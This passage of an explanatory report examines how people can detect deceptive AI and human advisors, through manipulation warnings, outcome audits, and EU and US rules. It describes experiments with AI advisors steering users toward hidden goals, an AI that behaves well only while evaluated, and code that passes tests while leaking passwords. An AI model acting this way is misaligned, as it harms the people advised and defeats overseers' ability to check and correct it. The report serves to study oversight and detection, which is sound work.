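Agreement among the AIs made people much more willing to follow them, but people hardly distinguished right majorities from wrong ones. The figures for wrong unanimous advice come from relatively few cases, so small differences between columns mean little.

Following a unanimous panel is sensible if its members make independent errors. If three independent advisors are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they are right about 93% of the time when they all agree. But if all three are copies of one system, they are still right only 70% of the time. A dishonest company could therefore run several advisors under different names to make its advice look more reliable.

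A single dissenter reduces this pressure. When participants in the reoffending and dating tasks disagreed with five unanimous AIs, they switched their answers about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 40% when one AI dissented. A lone dissenter could therefore weaken the influence of a dishonest majority or an honest one. None of Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs was meant to mislead, so the experiment did not test whether people can tell an honest dissenter from a dishonest one.

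### Disclosing conflicts of interest

Many rules require advisors to disclose conflicts of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found two reasons why disclosure can backfire. People generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the conflict. Advisors may also exaggerate more after disclosing it, because they expect people to discount their advice and because the disclosure makes them feel entitled to exaggerate.

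Suppose a house is worth $200,000 and an advisor who benefits from a high estimate says $215,000. A client who trusts the advisor is wrong by $15,000. If the advisor has to disclose the conflict of interest, they might say $235,000 instead. If the disclosure makes the client suspicious enough to take off $15,000, their estimate is $220,000, which is $5,000 further from the true value than it was without the disclosure.

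A later experiment on house prices found the same two effects. Advisors inflated their recommendations much more when the people estimating the prices knew about the advisors' conflicts of interest, and those people did not discount the advice enough.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying. A doctor with a conflict of interest, for example, may sincerely believe a biased recommendation, and the patient then has to guess how much to correct for the bias.

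Disclosure can also reduce trust in honest advisors. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research in which patients trusted doctors less if they believed that doctors accept gifts from drug companies. That caution helps patients only if the gifts affect the advice. The investors in Barron and Fries's study faced the same problem, because they could not easily tell which self-interested advisors were telling the truth.

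Disclosure still gives regulators and journalists a place to start looking. A client can also use it to decide when to seek a second opinion, although people rarely do this because it takes time and money and might insult their advisor.

### Warnings during a conversation

Disclosures usually come before the advice, while a warning can appear as someone is being steered. "Sponsored" labels barely reduced persuasion in the bookshop experiment. Two kinds of more detailed warning have had larger effects.

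*AI Watchdog* tested a cartoon dog that barks when software detects manipulation. The 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an AI that used manipulative tactics in 10 of its 28 messages. Some participants received no help, some read about the tactics beforehand, and others saw warnings during the conversation.

In the experiment with DISARM, a similar warning system, 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. About half saw labels that named the AI's tactics and explained its possible motives. The table compares the control groups with people who saw warnings during the conversation. The cartoon dog results are for the version that participants could dismiss without replying.

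| | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Watchdog*: manipulative messages that people flagged | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| *AI Watchdog*: decisions in which people followed the AI's steering | 71.7% | 53.7% |
| DISARM: how biased the advice seemed, from 1 to 7 | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| DISARM: average shift towards the AI's hidden goal, in points out of 100 | 15.3 | 3.3 |

The dismissable barking dog warnings changed what people did without making them flag more messages. In one decision, half of the control group chose a hotel that was more expensive and had worse reviews than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who saw these warnings. Participants who had to write a reply to each warning followed the AI 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

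The DISARM warnings changed people's opinions of the advice and how far the AI moved their beliefs. Participants who saw the warnings also said they were less likely to act on the advice, although the warnings had a larger effect on their trust in the AI's intentions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports that fewer than 5% of these participants' messages confronted the AI about its motives, and that they were about six times as likely to dispute what it had told them as to question its motives.

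Neither experiment shows that warnings help people tell honest advisors from dishonest ones. The DISARM study had no honest AI, and the compliance rate in *AI Watchdog* covers only decisions where the AI was manipulative. The warnings might have discouraged people from following good advice just as much.

The software distinguished manipulative messages from others fairly well. In the group that saw dismissable warnings, it flagged about 87% of the messages that were meant to be manipulative and about 23% of the others, a d′ of roughly 1.9. But manipulation was unusually common in this experiment. If only one message in 50 were manipulative, then at the same detection and false-alarm rates only about one warning in 14 would be correct, and people might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

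The DISARM warnings came from the AI's own plan for manipulating the person, which no real user would have. When the researchers had another AI model identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels barely matched those of human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. The large drop in belief change therefore shows what accurate warnings might achieve, but doesn't estimate how well a working detector would perform.

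Teaching people about manipulation beforehand has given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which such training improved people's judgment of misinformation without making them distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which people learned to recognise emotional manipulation but became no better at telling true claims from false ones unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people who read about the tactics beforehand did not flag significantly more messages or follow the AI significantly less.

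### Simpler choices

Simplifying a decision can protect people without making them more suspicious. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the routes drawn on the large mazes. Other changes to how advice is presented have also helped. *AI Watchdog* summarises research in which people judged claims better when an AI presented its assessment as a question instead of an explanation.

These changes make advice easier to check but do not change the options available. A regulator could go further by requiring standard products that differ only in price. The investors who bought the worse of two identical bonds would then have had to compare only the prices, though they would still have had to look for the alternative. A dishonest adviser who sold only standard products might still go undetected but would have fewer ways to do harm.

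Simplification hurts people who would benefit from a more complicated product. Suppose a standard product earns 5% a year, while a complicated one earns 6% for clients whose advisers recommend it honestly and 2% for clients whose advisers recommend it dishonestly. If clients can't tell which recommendations are dishonest, banning the complicated product would raise average returns only if more than 25% of them were. If clients could recognise half of the dishonest recommendations and choose the standard product instead, that threshold would rise to 40%. Simplification is therefore most valuable when clients are bad at detecting dishonest advice.

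A complete ban on the British Steel transfers would have prevented most of the harm, but it would also have denied a reasonable option to some of the members who received suitable advice. The regulator considered about 21% of the advice it reviewed suitable.

### Checking many clients' results together

People can learn whom to trust if they see how the advice turns out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI that was either always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that was right went on to persuade them 67% of the time, and the one that was wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

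Most clients receive too little feedback to learn in this way, but an auditor can combine results from many of them. In the earlier example, honest advice turns out well 60% of the time and dishonest advice 50%, so it takes about 147 recommendations to reach 20-to-1 odds of dishonesty. A client who receives one recommendation a month would need about 12 years. An auditor who follows 1,000 such clients of the same adviser sees about 33 results a day and would need four or five days.

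The auditor is also much better at distinguishing dishonest advisers from honest ones, with a d′ of about 6.4 after one month, compared with about 0.7 for the single client after a year. With a d′ that high, the auditor can set a threshold that identifies nearly every dishonest adviser of this kind and wrongly flags almost no honest ones.

This speed depends on several conditions. First, someone must know how the advice turned out. If the outcome takes a year to emerge, the audit takes a year and a few days, and for pensions the wait could be decades. An auditor can avoid the wait by having independent experts review the advice itself, but they may disagree when a case is ambiguous.

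The auditor also needs a complete record of what the adviser recommended. Without one, the auditor can't tell whether a bad outcome came from bad advice or from the client ignoring good advice. Advisers should not control these records, since the DNA analyst in Colorado avoided detection partly by leaving results out of hers.

The cases must also be comparable. An honest adviser who takes on difficult clients might succeed only half the time, just as often as the dishonest adviser in the example. Collecting more results would then make the auditor more confident in a false accusation.

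Finally, an overall average can hide harm to a few people. Suppose an adviser deals honestly with 990 clients and gives the other ten advice that always fails. The overall success rate falls only from 60% to 59.4%, and an auditor would need about 40,000 recommendations, or more than three years of results, to detect the difference. Checking each client separately would be much faster, because an honest adviser's client would almost never receive twelve bad recommendations in a row. A more careful adviser could make this check less effective by cheating the same ten people only some of the time, so auditors should also compare groups that are easy targets, such as elderly clients or foreign taxi passengers.

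An adviser's poor results can come from dishonesty or incompetence, so an auditor can check whether the mistakes tend to benefit the adviser. If an adviser has no bias and either kind of mistake is equally likely, about 50 of every 100 mistakes should raise the adviser's income, and chance would almost never produce 70. Such a pattern would not prove dishonesty, because the forensic psychologists whose scores favoured the side that hired them would show a similar one, and most of them did not seem to be lying.

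## Where AI advisors are used, and what the evidence implies

Audits that pool clients' results work fastest for advisors with many clients, and no human advisor has as many as a popular chatbot. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Whether people should rely on such a system depends partly on what they would do without it and how soon anyone would notice bad advice.

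### Who asks AI for advice

The health research organisation KFF (2026) reported in June that 29% of American adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. KFF's earlier poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% had used a chatbot for this purpose in the past year. One in five of these users, about 6% of all adults, gave the cost or availability of care as a major reason. Estimates vary with the question asked, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that at most a quarter of adults use chatbots for medical advice.

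Fewer people ask AI about money. About 20% of Americans had recently done so in a spring 2026 survey by Gallup and the investment firm Edward Jones, according to Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026). Fewer than one in three had confidence in the advice, compared with 79% for human financial advisers. But only about a third of those who sought financial advice went to a professional, while 73% did their own research online, according to The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that 35% turned to a relative. For many people, then, the alternative to AI is online research or a relative's advice.

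People who ask AI for financial advice don't always act on it, and estimates of how many do vary widely. In Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026), 25% of adults had used AI for their finances, but only 5% had made a specific investment because of it. Wealth Professional's *Two thirds of AI users already take money advice from chatbots* cites a poll by the company Credit Karma in which about 85% of those who asked AI for financial advice acted on it. That poll covered only people who already used generative AI, and following a budgeting tip would presumably count as acting.

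In a NerdWallet survey of Americans who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice, 39% said it had helped them and 29% said it had hurt them. Because luck affects such results, the figures are weak evidence of the quality of the advice.

The polls are less informative about law, software and government. Pew found that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work, which could include anything from drafting an email to choosing a legal strategy. In court, AI output can also serve as evidence. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, notes that groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union think parties already present AI output without an expert, especially in criminal cases. But a witness in hearing papers published by U.S. Courts (2026) had searched the case law and found no example involving generative AI. Both may be right, since facial recognition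 is also AI and many disputes over evidence never reach a published decision.

### How providers earn money

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads for American adults on ChatGPT's free plan and cheapest paid plan (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By the end of August, the ad business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year and operated in more than 40 countries. The system chooses ads to suit the conversation. In most campaigns, advertisers either pay per click or have the system optimize for an outcome, such as a purchase.

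OpenAI says that it labels ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence those answers. These assurances followed reports in December 2025 that OpenAI's models could prioritize sponsored content, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. When OpenAI announced its ad plans in January, Google had just said that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

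A labelled advertisement beside an independent answer is not manipulation, because the reader can see the advertiser's goal. The bookshop experiment therefore does not describe ChatGPT as OpenAI says it works, since the chatbot in the experiment promoted the sponsored books itself. OpenAI does have an incentive to make advertisements harder to tell apart from answers, but so far it is small on average, at about a dollar a year per weekly user. It could be much larger for particular questions, since a firm that sells pension transfers would pay far more for a customer than a bookseller would.

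An auditor could test OpenAI's promise by asking the same model the same questions with the advertising system on and off. Suppose an advertiser's product appears in 20% of answers without advertising and 23% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor would need about 2,300 answers with advertising and 2,300 without, so a user could not detect it from a single answer.

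### Five settings compared

The table rates five settings by the three kinds of complexity and by four features that affect whether anyone can catch bad advice. Ratings marked (J) are judgements. The others follow from the definition of the setting or from evidence in earlier sections, though translating that evidence into "medium" or "high" is always somewhat subjective.

| | Software or mathematics with automatic checks | Medical diagnosis | Retail investment | Litigation | Policy or military strategy |
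|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Low: a test or proof passes or fails | Medium to high: 28% of dentists recommended treating a patient who needed none | Medium to high: the regulator could not classify 32% of British Steel transfers | High: opposing experts often scored the same offender differently | High: experts disagree about aims as well as facts (J) |
| Branching | High: a program can take a vast number of paths (J) | Medium: several illnesses may fit, each needing further tests (J) | Medium: index funds are simple, but structured products have many conditions | High: every argument invites several replies (J) | Very high: rivals respond to each move (J) |
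| Volatility | Low: repeating a check usually gives the same result (J) | Medium: patients recover or get worse partly by chance (J) | High: yearly share returns have a standard deviation of about 15% | Medium: the choice of judge and jury matters (J) | High: unforeseen events can decide the outcome (J) |
| Verification cost | Low: a computer does the checking | Medium: scans and second opinions take time and money (J) | Mixed: low for fees, high for whether a product suits the client | High: mock jurors missed two of three flaws in a study | Very high: the important facts may be secret (J) |
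| Delay before outcomes are known | Seconds to hours (J) | Days to years (J) | Years, or decades for a pension | Months to years, and the truth may never emerge | Years, and historians may still disagree (J) |
| Reversibility | High until the software is in use (J) | Mixed: doctors can stop a drug but not undo an operation (J) | Mixed: a client can sell a fund but rarely undo a pension transfer (J) | Low: appeals are slow, and Texas executed Barefoot | Low: a government cannot take back a war (J) |
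| Pooling of outcomes | Easy: a computer can record every result (J) | Good: many patients have the same illness (J) | Good, unless clients all hold the same investments | Poor: cases differ in their facts (J) | Very poor: few situations are alike (J) |

Software has high branching but is still the easiest setting for catching bad advice, because a computer does the checking. However, the computer checks only what it is set up to test. A hostile advisor could write a program that passes every test but also leaks passwords, or give a valid proof of a slightly different theorem from the one the user wanted.

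The ratings also vary within each setting. A lawyer can confirm in minutes that a case cited by an AI exists, but may never know whether the AI was right to recommend a settlement. The table is therefore more useful for judging individual tasks than for approving or banning AI in a whole profession. Medicine and business need extra care, because people in the exam-question experiment trusted wrong answers most in those subjects.

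Delay matters more for an AI advisor than for a person, because an AI can advise so many people before the first results arrive. Suppose an auditor needs n outcomes to identify a dishonest advisor, who gives r recommendations a month, and each outcome takes D months to appear. By the time the auditor has enough outcomes, the advisor has given this many recommendations:

total = n + rD

In the earlier example of an advisor who lowers the success rate from 60% to 50%, n was 147. If outcomes take two years, a person who gives ten recommendations a month will have given 387 by the time 147 outcomes are known, including about 39 bad ones that an honest advisor would not have given. An AI that gives 100,000 a month will have given about 2.4 million, including about 240,000 extra bad ones. If outcomes appeared within a day, the AI would have given only about 3,500, including about 350 extra bad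 ones.

### Keeping AI advisors out

One response is to keep AI advisors out of settings where people cannot check their advice. The strongest reason is that an advisor's good behaviour on tasks people can check is weak evidence of how it will behave on tasks they cannot. In the door game with the trap, a dishonest advisor gives away the great prize to earn trust for the second choice. Zaman and colleagues found that how much an AI model manipulated in one task barely predicted how much it did so in another. A defence ministry would therefore have little reason to trust an AI's strategic advice just because the AI wrote good software.

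How reliable an advisor must be depends on the stakes. If good advice gains g compared with no advice, harmful advice loses l, and people follow all of it, a ban is better on average when the share of harmful advice exceeds g/(g + l). The threshold is 10% if good advice gains £100 and harmful advice loses £900, and about 0.1% if harmful advice loses a thousand times what good advice gains. Nobody can show that an advisor meets such a standard without scoring its answers, so the case for a ban is strongest where mistakes are irreversible and hard to recognise.

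A ban would also deprive people of accurate advice. Some Americans ask chatbots about their health because they cannot afford or get an appointment, and most people who seek financial guidance don't see a professional. Without AI, many of them would get worse advice or none. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody records the illnesses a chatbot would have recognised if the patient had been allowed to ask.

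A ban on AI advisors is also hard to enforce on individuals, who can ask a general-purpose chatbot a medical question at any time. A ban is more practical in a court or a ministry, which can control what its staff use.

### Using them because people are no better

The opposite response is that human advisors also fail. About 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and forensic psychologists gave scores that favoured the side that hired them. Clients and jurors could rarely check their advice either. If an AI is more accurate on average than human advisors, refusing its advice because nobody can verify it would hold the AI to a standard that people do not meet.

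AI advisors are also easier to experiment on than human experts. Murrie and colleagues had to stage a legal consultation to measure bias among forensic psychologists. An auditor could tell half the copies of an AI system that they were working for the prosecution and half that they were working for the defence, then compare thousands of scores. This works only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give an example of a system that recognises when it is being evaluated and stops its undesired behaviour until the evaluation ends.

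Replacing many human advisors with one AI also changes how the harm is distributed. Suppose 5% of 10,000 human advisors are dishonest, each advisor gives ten recommendations a month, and outcomes take two years to appear. With the numbers used above, the 500 dishonest advisors would give about 19,000 extra bad recommendations before auditors could identify them. If one AI gave all 100,000 monthly recommendations and had a 5% chance of being dishonest, it would give about 12,000 extra bad ones on average. However, there would be a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 240,000. A society might not recover from a sudden loss that large, even if it could recover from the steady losses caused by dishonest human advisors.

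A second opinion would also be less useful to clients, since copies of one AI tend to make the same mistakes. Unlike a human adviser, an AI cannot lose a licence or go to prison.

It is still unclear whether AI advisors are more or less dangerous than people when they deceive. There were too few Mafia games to tell, and professionals with reputations to protect might behave differently from the people who played.

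### Attaching conditions

A third response is to allow AI advisors only if someone logs their recommendations, has independent reviewers check a sample, and audits the outcomes. These conditions do not require the person receiving the advice to detect deception.

Reviewing a small random sample of recommendations can be effective if reviewers recognise bad advice. If they check 2% of recommendations, and 100 of all the recommendations are harmful, they have an 87% chance of checking at least one harmful recommendation. If they recognise only half of the harmful ones they check, their chance of finding one falls to 63%, and if they recognise one in ten, it falls to 18%. Ambiguity makes these reviews less effective because it makes bad advice harder to recognise, for reviewers as well as for the person receiving it.

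The provider can also limit harm by starting with fewer recommendations. If the AI in the earlier example gave 1,000 recommendations a month instead of 100,000 until the first outcomes were known, it would give about 2,400 extra bad recommendations before auditors could identify it, rather than 240,000. But 99% of the people who might have benefited from good advice would have to wait two years.

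Logging also reduces privacy. Conversations about illness, debt or a lawsuit are among the most private that people have, and some people would ask fewer questions if they knew an auditor might read the logs. Large providers can afford reviews more easily than small ones. Weak conditions may be worse than none because they reassure clients, as the SEC's examinations reassured Madoff's investors.

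I think deceptive advice is easiest to detect in medicine and retail investment, where auditors can pool many similar cases. It is harder to detect in litigation, although the opposing side has its own reasons to look for errors. In military strategy, a government can log the advice and ask other experts to challenge it, but outcome audits would be almost useless, so its main choice is between keeping the AI out and accepting a risk it cannot measure.

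### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation under Article 5(1)(a). According to the Commission's guidelines, a provider or user of an AI system breaks this rule only if four conditions hold:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses the system in the EU.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
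- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the techniques, the changed behaviour and the harm. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The manipulation does not have to be intentional, since a system may learn deceptive techniques in training. A system's incidental false statements may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. Regulators, like advisees, must therefore distinguish deception from honest error.

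The requirement of significant harm also excludes much ordinary manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold as high and notes that many advertising techniques remain legal. A chatbot that steered a saver towards a slightly more expensive bond might not do enough harm to meet it, although the guidelines allow regulators to consider the scale of the harm. Consumer protection law may still apply.

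The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make it possible for human overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of writing this psychological concept into the Act. Awareness alone may not help much, since someone can know that people trust machines too readily and still be unable to tell which recommendation is wrong.

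*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how to establish whether human oversight of AI meets the law. One direct test would be to give overseers a mixture of sound and harmful recommendations, then measure how often they catch the harmful ones and how often they wrongly reject the sound ones. A hospital could use this test to find out whether its doctors exercise real control over the AI or merely have permission to overrule it.

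An amendment in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed when some of these rules apply.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 5's ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 (unchanged) |
| New bans in Article 5 on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 14, for uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
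| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The examples in the last two rows come from the National Law Review. The rules generally cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

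Article 14 does not apply to many of the uses in the comparison table. Investment advice is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Act excludes AI used only for military purposes. Article 14 does apply to AI that helps judges interpret the law, but generally not to AI that helps a litigant's lawyer.

Neither article's requirements depend directly on how easily someone can verify the advice. However, Article 14 requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves room to consider ease of verification. It requires separate checks by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, with exceptions for policing and border control.

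### Financial duties and American courts

A registered investment adviser in the United States must act in clients' best interests, even when software produces the advice. EU rules also make investment firms responsible for ensuring that automated advice suits the client. The law is less clear for a general-purpose chatbot, because its provider may not be registered as an adviser. Whether an answer counts as regulated advice can depend on how personal it is and whether someone pays for it. A saver could therefore receive the same recommendation from an adviser's software and from a chatbot, but have much stronger legal protection in the first case.

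These duties generally do not depend on how hard the advice is to check, although EU rules treat complex products differently. A firm that sells a complex product without giving advice must first ask about the client's knowledge and experience, a step it can often skip for simple products. The rule protects clients who might not understand the product, but it does not make the firm's claims easier to verify.

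The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 addresses verification more directly. American courts already require expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, but a party might avoid that requirement by presenting an AI's conclusion through a technician who ran the system and knows nothing about how it works. Furman, the judge who chairs the committee drafting the rule, explains that nobody can cross-examine an AI, and that its faults may be "buried in the program and difficult to detect".

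Under the May 2026 draft, a party offering AI evidence without an expert witness would have to meet the standards for expert testimony. It would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof of reliability, and some commentators suggested unbiased validation tests for this purpose. The other side would also receive notice so it could prepare a response.

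The draft therefore allows AI evidence only if the party that wants to use it can demonstrate its reliability. A saver using a chatbot, by contrast, has to check the advice alone. But the rule would apply only to evidence at trial, so a lawyer could still follow an AI's bad advice about whether to settle.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. In May 2026, the committee chose to study the proposal further instead of advancing it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's project on AI rules.
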